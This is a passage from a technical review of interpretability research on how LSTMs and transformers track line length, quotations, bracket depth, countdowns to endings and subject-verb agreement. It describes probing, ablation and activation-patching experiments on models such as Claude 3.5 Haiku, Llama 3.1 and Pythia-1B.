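Howitt and colleagues also asked whether the model has one general expectation of a gap or several separate ones. They retrained it with 864 extra sentences like "It is these snacks that Mary bought". This did not teach it to expect the gap in "These snacks, Mary bought today", and it made the model worse at recognising islands in sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy". They conclude that the network learns each construction separately. If so, "what" and "these snacks" may produce different internal states, even though a linguist would say that both signal a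 missing noun phrase later in the sentence.

The review *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes the evidence on islands as largely positive for pretrained language models. But it reports that these models miss known exceptions, in which a gap inside an island is acceptable, and that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn some islands under stricter tests. The Wikipedia LSTM was trained on 90 million words, which is within that range.

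### An internal state inferred from the outside

All these experiments measure output probabilities or text sampled from them. Like the agreement studies, they show that an LSTM's state carried the information forward, but not which units held it.

The probabilities also don't show why the expectation weakens after a long modifier. The information may fade from the memory cells, or it may survive there but be outweighed by other signals. Lakretz and colleagues suspected the latter in some agreement errors. The syntax unit found in the Wikipedia LSTM is an obvious candidate to test, but the evidence about it comes from work on agreement. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) have begun to study how transformers handle fillers and gaps internally.

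A model doesn't need to represent a nurse, an office or any other content of the upcoming clause to make the end of the sentence less likely, so none of this is evidence of a plan.

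## What do units that track line length, quotations and brackets show?

In the clause experiments, researchers inferred an LSTM's internal state from its outputs. Several years earlier, Karpathy and colleagues had directly examined single memory cells in LSTMs that processed text one character at a time. At the character level, text has simple structures that open and close at visible points, such as quotations, printed lines and blocks of computer code.

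"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" describes some networks trained on *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters, and others trained on the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million. The networks had one to three layers of 64 to 512 units.

The researchers then coloured passages of text according to the value in one unit's cell and looked for recognisable patterns. One unit started each line with a high value, which fell slowly with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotations, code comments, or the parentheses after "if". Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. In networks of this kind, only about one unit in twenty shows a pattern that people can readily name.

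### How one cell can measure a line

We can build a unit like this by hand using only the LSTM update from the start of this account, cₜ = f·cₜ₋₁ + i·g. At a newline, the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is 1, which resets the cell to 1. At every other character, the forget gate is 1, the input gate is 1/35 and the candidate is −1, so the cell's value falls by 1/35.

| Characters since the newline | Cell value | Output with the gate open |
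|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 | −0.71 | −0.61 |
| 70 | −1.00 | −0.76 |

If the unit's output weight to the newline character is −6, the unit divides the odds of a newline by nearly 100 at the start of a line and multiplies them by nearly 100 at the 70th character. This is useful throughout the line because the network has to choose between a space and a newline at the end of every word.

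A unit can also track position in a line without counting. With a forget gate of 0.97 and a closed input gate, a starting value of 1 would shrink to 0.16 after 60 characters and 0.12 after 70. The value keeps falling, but it hardly changes over the last ten characters, when the line is about to break. Karpathy and colleagues describe their unit as "slowly decaying", which fits both counting and this kind of decay.

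Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can count without limit. When its input and forget gates are both at 1, a candidate value of 1 adds one to the cell and a candidate value of −1 subtracts one. Training can find and keep this solution fairly easily because the gates only have to be at the ends of their range. A simple recurrent network squashes its whole state into the range from −1 to 1 at every step, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network blends its old state with a new value from that same range, so neither can hold a count that keeps growing.

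A small LSTM and a small GRU were trained to recognise strings of n "a"s followed by exactly n "b"s, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256, and it had a cell whose value rose through the "a"s and fell through the "b"s. Beyond n = 256, small errors added up. If each "a" adds 0.99 and each "b" subtracts 0.98, for example, the counter is off by a full step after a hundred of each. The GRU had no clear counter and began to accept strings with one "b" too many once n passed 38, well within its training range.

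These networks learned from strings labelled right or wrong, so the experiment shows what an LSTM can learn, but not what it does learn from ordinary text. Tracking the length of a 70-character line also doesn't require unlimited counting. On *War and Peace*, Karpathy and colleagues' best GRU slightly outperformed their best LSTM.

### Staying inside a quotation

The quotation unit stayed on through one quotation of about 230 characters, although the training program had sent gradients back through only 100. At that distance, an error at the closing quotation mark could not have directly corrected what the network did at the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. This is plausible because the network applies the same weights at every character, so a rule equivalent to "keep this value until the next quotation mark"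 works as well at the 200th character as at the 20th.

Holding a value for 230 characters requires precision. If the forget gate alone preserved the value, it would have to average about 0.997 for half the value to remain. At 0.99, only a tenth would remain. Karpathy and colleagues found several units whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time and called them "nearly perfect integrators", but 0.9 is far too low a threshold to show that a unit could hold a value this long.

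A unit without gates can also hold a value by renewing it at each step. Suppose a unit in a simple recurrent network computes its next value from its current value h as tanh(2h). If it starts at 0.5, it moves to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.5, it settles near −0.96. Small disturbances die out, so the unit can store "inside" or "outside" indefinitely. It could not store a position in a line this way, because every positive starting value settles at the same value.

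Hermans and Schrauwen (2013), in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, inferred that something similar happened in networks without gates, which they had trained to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. Their main network had five recurrent layers, and each layer contributed separately to the score of every possible next character. They could therefore plot each layer's contribution for a closing parenthesis at any moment.

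In one passage, 296 characters separated the opening parenthesis from the closing one. The top layer's contribution to predicting the closing parenthesis was strongly raised throughout and fell as soon as the parenthesis closed. The network's overall probability for that character was extremely low outside the parentheses and rose only at certain points inside them. This signal, too, lasted longer than the training sequences, which were 250 characters long.

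Hermans and Schrauwen's plot is more direct evidence of expectation than a cell's value shown in colour, because it shows a contribution to the score of a later character. A cell's value might have no effect on any prediction.

When a parenthesis contained several sentences, the network's probability of closing it dropped at the first full stop, although full stops in abbreviations like "e.g." had no such effect. Few parentheses run past the end of a sentence, so the output behaved more like an estimate of whether a closing parenthesis was likely than a record of whether one was still open. The hidden state might still have held that record without affecting the output. The network also did not respond to parentheses that opened at the start of a sentence and could not handle nested parentheses, perhaps because both are rare.

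Hermans and Schrauwen also had their networks continue 2,000 passages that ended in an opening parenthesis. They counted a failure if no closing parenthesis appeared within 500 characters or if the network opened another parenthesis. The main network failed 12% of the time. A five-layer network in which only the top layer fed the output failed 16% of the time, and a single-layer network with about as many parameters failed 28% of the time.

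### How much memory nested brackets need

If there is only one type of bracket, a network can handle nesting by counting the brackets still open. *LSTMVis* (2016), which describes a tool for inspecting hidden states, includes an LSTM trained on an artificial language with parentheses nested up to four deep. Its cells changed mainly at parentheses, and several seemed to track the depth. But the language also contained digits that had to match the current depth, so the network needed the depth to predict the next digit, whether or not it also used it to anticipate closing parentheses.

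With several types of bracket, the network has to track the order in which brackets were opened, as a stack does, and not just how many of each type are open. The strings "([" and "[(" each leave one round and one square bracket open, but the next bracket to close must be square after "([" and round after "[(".

How many units this takes is the subject of a proof by Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. With k types of bracket and m brackets open, there are kᵐ possible stacks. Any two of them require different closing brackets at some point, so the network must represent them by different states. If each unit stores p bits, d units can be in at most 2^(dp) states. Therefore

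2^(dp) ≥ kᵐ, which means d ≥ (m · log₂ k) / p

No network can do better, whatever its update rule. Hewitt and colleagues designed an LSTM that comes within a constant factor of this limit. For k types of bracket nested up to m deep, it uses 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100,000 types of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of three, it needs 150 units. An older construction, which gives each possible stack its own unit, would need about 10²⁰ units. Clauses in human language rarely nest more than three deep, so memory size alone should not stop an ordinary LSTM from tracking them.

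The design divides the memory cells into m slots:

- When a bracket opens, the input gates open only at the first empty slot, and the forget gates keep everything already stored.
- When a bracket closes, the forget gates erase the last full slot.
- The output gates reveal only the last full slot, which holds the bracket that has to close next.

After "([", the network must predict that a closing square bracket is allowed and a closing round one is not. The round bracket stored in the lower slot does not affect which closing bracket may come next, but the network will need it as soon as the square one has closed. The lower slots in this design are therefore a very clear example of lookahead.

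Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size the formula gives, on languages with up to 128 types of bracket and nesting depths of three and five. After training on 20 million symbols, the networks predicted the right closing bracket with an error below 0.0001, even on strings up to twice as long as those in training. In the larger languages, they had encountered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so they could not have memorised each one. However, the test measured only predictions, and a trained network may store the stack differently from the hand-built design.

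### What a 20-character window misses

Besides using coloured text, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with a model that predicts each character from only the preceding 20, using statistics about what followed those characters in the training text. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| 20-character model | 1.195 | 0.889 |
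| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

On the novel, this difference means the LSTM typically gave the correct character a probability of about 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the 20-character model. Karpathy and colleagues call the overall result weak evidence that the LSTM uses long context, partly because the statistical method behind the 20-character model was designed for words.

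The results for particular characters are stronger. The novel has a newline about every 70 characters, so when one is due, the previous one is usually far outside the 20-character model's window. The LSTM gave newlines a much higher probability than that model did. Spaces were also among the characters on which the LSTM gained most, which would be expected if tracking the line helps it rule out newlines as well as predict them. On the Linux code, the largest gains were on brackets, whitespace and other characters that organise a program.

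Karpathy and colleagues sorted the results for the closing brace, which ends a block of code, by the distance back to the matching opening brace. The LSTM's advantage over the 20-character model grew up to a distance of about 60 characters, then stayed roughly level to the end of the chart at 400. They suggest that the LSTM may have trouble keeping track of braces beyond 60 characters. But the 20-character model cannot see the opening brace at any of these distances, so the LSTM's advantage should have shrunk if it had lost track of the brace too. The level stretch could equally mean that the LSTM kept the signal once it had stored it. The chart also doesn't show what the signal was, since the indentation of each line reveals much of the nesting without any memory of the brace itself.

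An LSTM could keep track of an open quotation for 230 characters, but similar networks had trouble using a recent word to predict its repetition. In a sentence such as "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" nearly always failed in the same way on the second, a few words later.

Increasing the LSTM's size mostly improved short-range predictions. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever a model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors on the novel than one with a twenty-sixth of the parameters, but statistics over at most nine characters could also have fixed about 36,000 of the errors it avoided.

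All these comparisons concern whole networks. They show that the LSTM used information from more than 20 characters back to predict newlines. The line-length unit is an obvious candidate for the source of that information, but no experiment linked the unit to these predictions.

### Does the network use these units?

Karpathy and colleagues chose the units by eye and did not ablate them. Their largest network had more than 1,500 units, and anyone who looks through that many will find some with familiar-looking patterns.

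Measuring how well a unit matches a property is a partial remedy. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) studied character-level LSTMs trained on text without spaces between words. It predicted word boundaries from one unit's activation, using a classifier with a single adjustable number, and compared this with a classifier that read the whole hidden layer. In all three languages tested, the single-unit classifier achieved much of the full-layer classifier's performance. On a harder test with new words, it did better than the full-layer classifier in German.

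A unit's value can closely match a property of the text without affecting the network's output. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, tested for such an effect with a unit that tracked sentiment. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time, and found a unit whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. On film reviews, a threshold on this one unit classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. They then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were favourable when the unit was fixed at 1 and all contained complaints when it was fixed at −1, though some of those also contained praise.

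The same experiment would be easy to run on the line-length unit. If the network relies on this unit, holding it at its early-line value should make newlines rare, and holding it at its late-line value should make lines short. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) intervened in this way on the character count inside a transformer, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

If ablating the unit had no effect, the result would also be inconclusive, because other units might carry the same count. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a language model that is not an LSTM. One of the model's units distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit changed the predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a measure of loss slightly larger than a bit. Removing the whole direction that carried the distinction,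 across all units, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Many units shared the information, so no single unit was necessary.

### Distance travelled and distance left

Even if the network uses the line-length unit, that unit only measures how many characters of the line have passed. It indicates how many remain only because the lines in this edition of *War and Peace* are of similar length, a regularity that the network's weights can exploit. On text with 40-character lines, a unit of this kind would start from the same value and fall at the same rate, so the network would predict line breaks too late. The exact position of a break also depends on whether the next word fits, and a count of past characters contains no information about that word.

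The count nevertheless supports an expectation, because it can raise the probability of a newline as the line fills up.

Memory and expectation are harder to separate for the quotation unit, because "a quotation has opened" and "a closing mark is still due" are the same information, as with the number of a subject and the number of its verb. But predicting the closing mark may have little to do with why the unit forms. Dialogue in a novel uses "I" and "you" more often than the narration does, and comments in a program are written in English. A unit that marks these stretches would help to predict many of the characters inside them, so training could produce it even if quotations never had to close. The unit would then be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense. This would also help to explain why the signal lasts so long, since Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found that a network retains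 an early symbol much better when the symbol helps with predictions along the way.

Some translation systems do have a unit that measures how much of the sentence is left to write. In the systems that Xing Shi, Kevin Knight and Deniz Yuret studied in 2016, one recurrent network reads the source sentence and passes its final state to another, which writes the translation. They found a unit whose activation fell with each source word and rose with each word of the translation. Around the time it returned to zero, the probability of ending the sentence jumped. If each word moved the unit by 0.1, an eight-word sentence would leave it at −0.8, and after five words of translation it would be at −0.3, with three words left.

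Unlike the line-length unit, which starts every line from the same value, the translation unit starts from a value that depends on the source sentence. As long as the translation is about as long as the source, the unit's activation is a running estimate of how many words remain, which counts as anticipation of length.

The match in timing does not prove that the unit makes the translation stop, but ablating the unit would test whether it does. Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) used ablation on a related task in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*. They trained pairs of recurrent networks to read an English word as a series of speech sounds and then reproduce it. They then removed units and examined the resulting errors.

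A countdown of this kind limits how many words will follow but doesn't select them. It would count as a plan only if it also influenced which words come before the end, for instance by favouring a shorter phrase when little room is left.

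## How do transformers track line length and open brackets?

The line-length unit that Karpathy and colleagues found measures how much of a line has passed, which is enough to predict the next newline only if all lines are about equally long. Gurnee and colleagues studied text whose line length varies between documents. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary before a fixed limit. The limits ran from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, gave newlines a high probability in the right places at every limit.

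In the main example, two finished lines about engineers choosing an element come before the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The limit is 50 characters per line and the unfinished line has 42, leaving room for 8. The continuation " aluminum.", with its space and full stop, needs 10, so a newline should come first. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits.

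The model's input is a sequence of numbered tokens, with no character counts and no mark for the limit. Even a careful reader could not work out the limit exactly. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. (A limit of 52 would just have left room for "aluminum.")

### How attention heads count characters

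A token's input embedding contains information about the token's length. In the first layer, a few attention heads use these lengths to estimate the number of characters since the last newline.

For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The share of attention still on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began. The head converts that token count into characters at about four per token, then corrects the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.

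An imaginary head might attend only to the newline for four tokens and then be able to look back over eight. While it attends only to the newline, it contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. Once the newline is out of its range, the line must have at least 12 tokens, and the head contributes about 48. This estimate is crude, but the real heads have different ranges, and their sum is much finer. The summed output of five first-layer heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93. Including second-layer heads, for a total of 11, raises the R² to 0.97. The second-layer heads work similarly but also use the first layer's estimate.

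Probes trained to estimate the count after the second layer were still typically off by about 5 characters, more than the 2 by which "aluminum." overruns the line. The model itself may extract the count more precisely than the probes do.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that a separately trained dictionary picks out, and it tends to stand for one concept. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range, and the ranges widen at higher counts. At "called", the features for counts of 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 are both active.

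The researchers then averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions account for 95% of the variation among these averages. Within them, the averages form a winding curve that resembles a helix from some angles, and the ten features mark points along it.

A single number would be a poor way to represent the count because an attention head compares a query with a key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. If the query were just the count and the key just the limit, a count of 42 and a limit of 50 would score 2,100, with 8 characters left on the line. A count of 60 and a limit of 100 would score 6,000, with 40 characters left. No threshold on this score could pick out the lines that are about to end.

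On a curve, a head can instead rotate one quantity to line up with the other. In the simplest version, the count c and the limit k are both points on a circle, at angles ωc and ωk. If the head's weights rotate the count forward by the equivalent of d characters, the score is

cos(ωk)·cos(ω(c + d)) + sin(ωk)·sin(ω(c + d)) = cos(ω(k − c − d))

This score is highest when k − c = d, that is, when exactly d characters remain, whatever the limit is. But a single circle gives a broad peak. If a full turn covers 150 characters, the score three characters away is still above 99% of the maximum. A curve that also winds through more dimensions keeps neighbouring counts further apart. The circle is a fair approximation to the real curve, since combinations of such waves capture at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible directions.

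### Estimating the room left

The model represents the length of each finished line at the newline that ends it. Attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this length with the current count by the kind of rotation just described. When the count comes close to the earlier length, these heads attend strongly to the newline.

One such head isn't enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters are left. The model has sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset, and each head's output changes most over a different range of distances. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter near the end of a line.

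The model's estimate of the distance to the end of the line is lookahead in a stricter sense than a count of past characters, because the line end has not yet appeared and no earlier token contains that distance. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines when they differ slightly. It might use the longest or an average that favours recent lines.

### Checking whether the next word fits

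Whether to break the line depends on the length of the next word as well as the room left, since "tin" would fit where "aluminum" does not. Late in the model, some features become active only if the likely next word is too long for the remaining space. In the aluminum example, one of these features makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching limit. Other features have the opposite effect when a word just fits.

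The model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one position where the line ended and one where it continued, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time.

A model could also handle this by taking the probability of every word that is too long and adding it to the newline's. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to do so, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions on the same text without newlines. It is unknown how it handles several likely words of different lengths, or words that take several tokens.

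The model also uses the space left on one line to infer the length of the next word. After a line that ended early, some features represent how many characters were left over. If there were nine, the next word is probably at least nine characters long, since a shorter one would have fit on the previous line.

The newline comes before "aluminum", so a word the model has not yet written is affecting the token before it. This meets half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. The other half requires that the representation of "aluminum" at "called" also cause the model to write that word after the newline. The model might instead choose the word again after the newline, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test which happens.

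### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers set the directions that contain it to zero at one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly at all otherwise. Removing the directions that represent how much room is left on the line had the same effect.

They also replaced the count in the aluminum example. If μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c the average at some other count, the new activation is

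a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers at the last two words, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing the activation only within the six directions changed whether the model broke the line. Replacing the estimate of the room left also changed the prediction. Together with the ablations, these results are much stronger evidence than exists for any of the line-length or quotation units in Karpathy and colleagues' LSTMs.

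Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks a place where it can make sense to start counting in records of code changes. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, originally 0.79.

Almost any odd insertion might disturb a prediction, so the researchers tested 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, mainly strings used in code or as separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to reduce its probability more.

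### How this differs from the LSTM's falling cell

The LSTM unit relies on a typical line length learned in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead infers the limit from the text it is given, computes the remaining distance, and then takes the next word into account. It also spreads the count over many attention heads and recomputes it at every token, whereas an LSTM cell updates one running total, in which an error would persist until the next newline.

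Some of this is due to training data and input format rather than architecture. Karpathy and colleagues trained their network on a single novel with lines of about 70 characters, so inferring a limit would have helped it little. It also read one character at a time, which makes counting characters far easier. An LSTM trained on text with many line lengths might learn to compare the count with the lengths of earlier lines. The falling cell is only one unit, so it doesn't show what the rest of the network computed.

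### Do open models count the same way?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline where one was due, and trained a linear probe at every layer to estimate the number of characters since the last newline.

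| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest to largest | 12–20% | 0.36 (smallest) | 6 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this to differences in the training text. The count is about equally easy to read from both Pythia models, yet one predicts newlines nearly twice as often as the other, so a readable count is not enough for breaking lines well.

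In most of these models the average states again formed a smooth curve, though three directions were usually enough, compared with six in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best layer in each of these models was the third or later, whereas a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku already reached an R² of 0.985 after the second layer.

Part of that disagreement may come from the test. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, the characters used and the characters left always add up to 150, so a probe can succeed by reading either one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters left appears in later layers than the number used, so a probe that relied on characters left would do best at a later layer. Text with several limits is needed to tell which number a probe reads.

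In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whereas Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the models they studied. On text with line limits of up to 300 characters, the Llama model's first predicted newline missed the limit by 13.5 characters on average. Removing the three directions that held the character count at layer 5 made this error much larger, while removing three random directions had almost no effect.

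Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model by training only the shape of the curve. They rewarded internal states that lay close to an ideal helix and ignored the model's predictions. The average error still fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on newlines. But when they copied just the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9. So the model needs the count, but an imprecise count is not the main cause of its errors. Training must also have changed something else, perhaps how later layers use the count.

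### Counting down to other endings

Comparing the current position with an expected length would be useful for more than line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given final word. For sentences of up to ten words, the model almost always produced exactly the right length.

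Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. Their queries represent the current position, and their keys represent the target length. The queries and keys lie on matching curves, like those of the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The model can also infer the target length. The researchers gave it two random strings of equal length, each between delimiters, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the two closing delimiters with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This shows that the model stores the inferred length at the delimiter that closes each earlier string, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line length at the newline. In ordinary text, the output of the countdown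 heads also signalled the approaching end of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets embedded in news articles.

Dunefsky and colleagues identified the three heads by the size of their outputs, so the causal evidence is more about where the length is stored than about what each head does. They call the sentence task "planning", but their patching experiment cannot show that the target length shapes the words before the last one, because it used only pairs of prompts for which the model had written the same opening words at both lengths.

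### Closing a quotation

A quotation has no target length, and a transformer can handle part of the problem of closing it by looking back at the opening mark. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double.

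The circuit has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which makes the model favour the matching closing mark. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues fixed every other component at its average activation, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the circuit.

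The LSTM's quotation unit stays on throughout the quotation, but no component of the transformer circuit has to. The task was to choose between two closing marks at a point where one was due, so the transformer circuit determines which mark comes next, not when the quotation should end. An LSTM unit that is on inside any quotation could help predict when it ends.

There is some evidence that ordinary transformers work similarly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and used the maps to transfer that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of mark.

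### Estimating bracket depth

In another task, a sparse model had to close a Python list with one square bracket, or with two if the list was nested. It uses a shortcut in which one attention head attends evenly over the context and so averages a signal that is high at opening brackets. A later head applies a threshold to that average.

Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens of context, a flat list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit classifies it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the average and makes the circuit classify the list as nested.

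Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. Long lists also misled ordinary dense models of similar ability. An LSTM counter like the one Weiss and colleagues described would not be diluted this way, because it adds to a running total without dividing by the length of the text.

The evidence about bracket depth in larger models is weaker. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes to read depths from 0 to 10 in two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen3 model. The probes were right at least 99% of the time on their training data but only 53 to 57% of the time on new data, where guessing would score about 9%. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes learned which bracket tokens tended to occur at which depth.

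They describe the average states for the different bracket depths as lying along one dimension. But in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the average state for depth 0 was distinct, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. That looks more like a signal that the text is inside brackets than a count of how many are open.

Results were clearer for Python indentation. Probes identified the indentation level about 94% of the time on new data in all three models, and the averages needed two or three dimensions. In the Qwen3 model, some heads strongly rearranged these averages while keeping them in order, somewhat as the boundary heads rearrange the character count. The Gemma models showed much less of this. When Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions with those from a token at another level, the probes' accuracy fell by about half or more. They did not measure whether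 the models' own predictions changed, so it is unclear whether the models use these directions to produce code.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) did change the predictions. They gave seven ordinary models lines of code such as "print(str(str(456", which needs three closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so a model must choose the right number in one step. All seven models did this perfectly for one and two parentheses, but every GPT-2 model failed every time with four.

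Many attention heads and neurons contributed to the choice of closing token, and most were reliable only for one number of parentheses. One neuron in CodeLlama, a model for writing code, promoted the four-parenthesis token when four were needed but unavoidably promoted the three-parenthesis token too. One attention head in the same model was right almost every time, compared with 96% of the time for the model as a whole. This head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

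Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2. In some models, accuracy rose from 0% to about 100%. These models therefore already contained the right answer, but less reliable components had outweighed it. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that their LSTM's agreement errors had the same cause.

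## Do transformers store pending grammar or look it up when they need it?

An LSTM has to carry the grammatical number of "boy" through every word of "near the cars", while a transformer can look it up at "boy" when it needs to predict the verb. But the transformer might instead pass the number along much as an LSTM does, with one attention head copying it from "boy" to "near", another from "near" to "the", and a third from "the" to "cars".

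Activation patching can distinguish storage from lookup. We can run a transformer on "The boy near the cars" and replace only the vectors at "near" and "the" with those from "The boys near the cars". Those words are the same in both sentences, so their vectors can differ only in information from the subject. If the model passes the subject's number along through these words, its preference should shift from "greets" towards "greet". If it reads the number directly from "boy", nothing should change. A second test replaces only what the attention heads at "cars" read from "boy" with what they would read from "boys". Here the preference should shift if the model looks the number up, and stay the same if it passes the number along.

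The model predicts the verb from the last word it has read, so the number has to reach "cars". It can get there in an early or late layer, so asking when a transformer moves the number partly means asking which layer moves it.

### One head that fetches the number

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the second test in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads each. Their sentences began with phrases like "The guard near the doctors", and they compared verb forms such as "is" and "are". They measured the model's preference as the log of the ratio of the right form's probability to the wrong form's. The average was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1. Swapping the subject between singular and plural changed the average to −3.48.

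They then left the sentence alone and replaced the output of a single head in layer 13 with its output on the sentence with the other subject. The preference fell from 3.48 to −1.25. As a share of the full swing, that is

(3.48 − (−1.25)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) ≈ 0.68

One head out of 128 produced about two thirds of the effect of changing the subject. Replacing its output with an average value, which removes the information about grammatical number without signalling the opposite number, eliminated 67% of the original preference. No other head accounted for more than about 14% on either measure.

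To find out where this head gets the number, Yao and colleagues repeated the replacement for one earlier position at a time. Replacing what the head read at the subject had the largest effect. Replacing what it read at the preposition had about half as much effect, and replacing what it read at "the" or the last noun had almost none.

The model therefore mostly looks up the subject's number directly when it needs it, but it also reads a copy stored at the preposition. "Near" has no number of its own, so any number information there must have come from "guard" in an earlier layer. The model developed this indirect route after direct lookup. About an eighth of the way through training, the preposition route was only an eighth as strong as the subject route, and before that the model had relied on two other heads that read almost exclusively from the subject.

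The rest of the circuit consists of 18 neurons (single components of the layers that process each position separately). Ten respond at the subject. They are strongly active for plural nouns and nearly silent for singular nouns and for words that aren't nouns, so the absence of a plural signal marks a singular subject. The other eight act on the verb forms at the last position. Three of them favour the correct form and five, oddly, work against it. Replacing the head and all 18 neurons together produced 83% of the full swing. Within the head, a single direction out of 256 carried nearly all the information about grammatical number.

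The same circuit accounted for most of the model's preference in sentences with relative clauses and in 80 sentences from Wikipedia. It also worked when a verb directly followed "The guard", so the neurons at the subject are useful for predicting the next word, as Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis would predict. The circuit failed when an adverb came last, as in "The guard near the doctors often", perhaps because its final neurons depend on the last word being a noun. The model must use other components in such sentences, and Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as complete.

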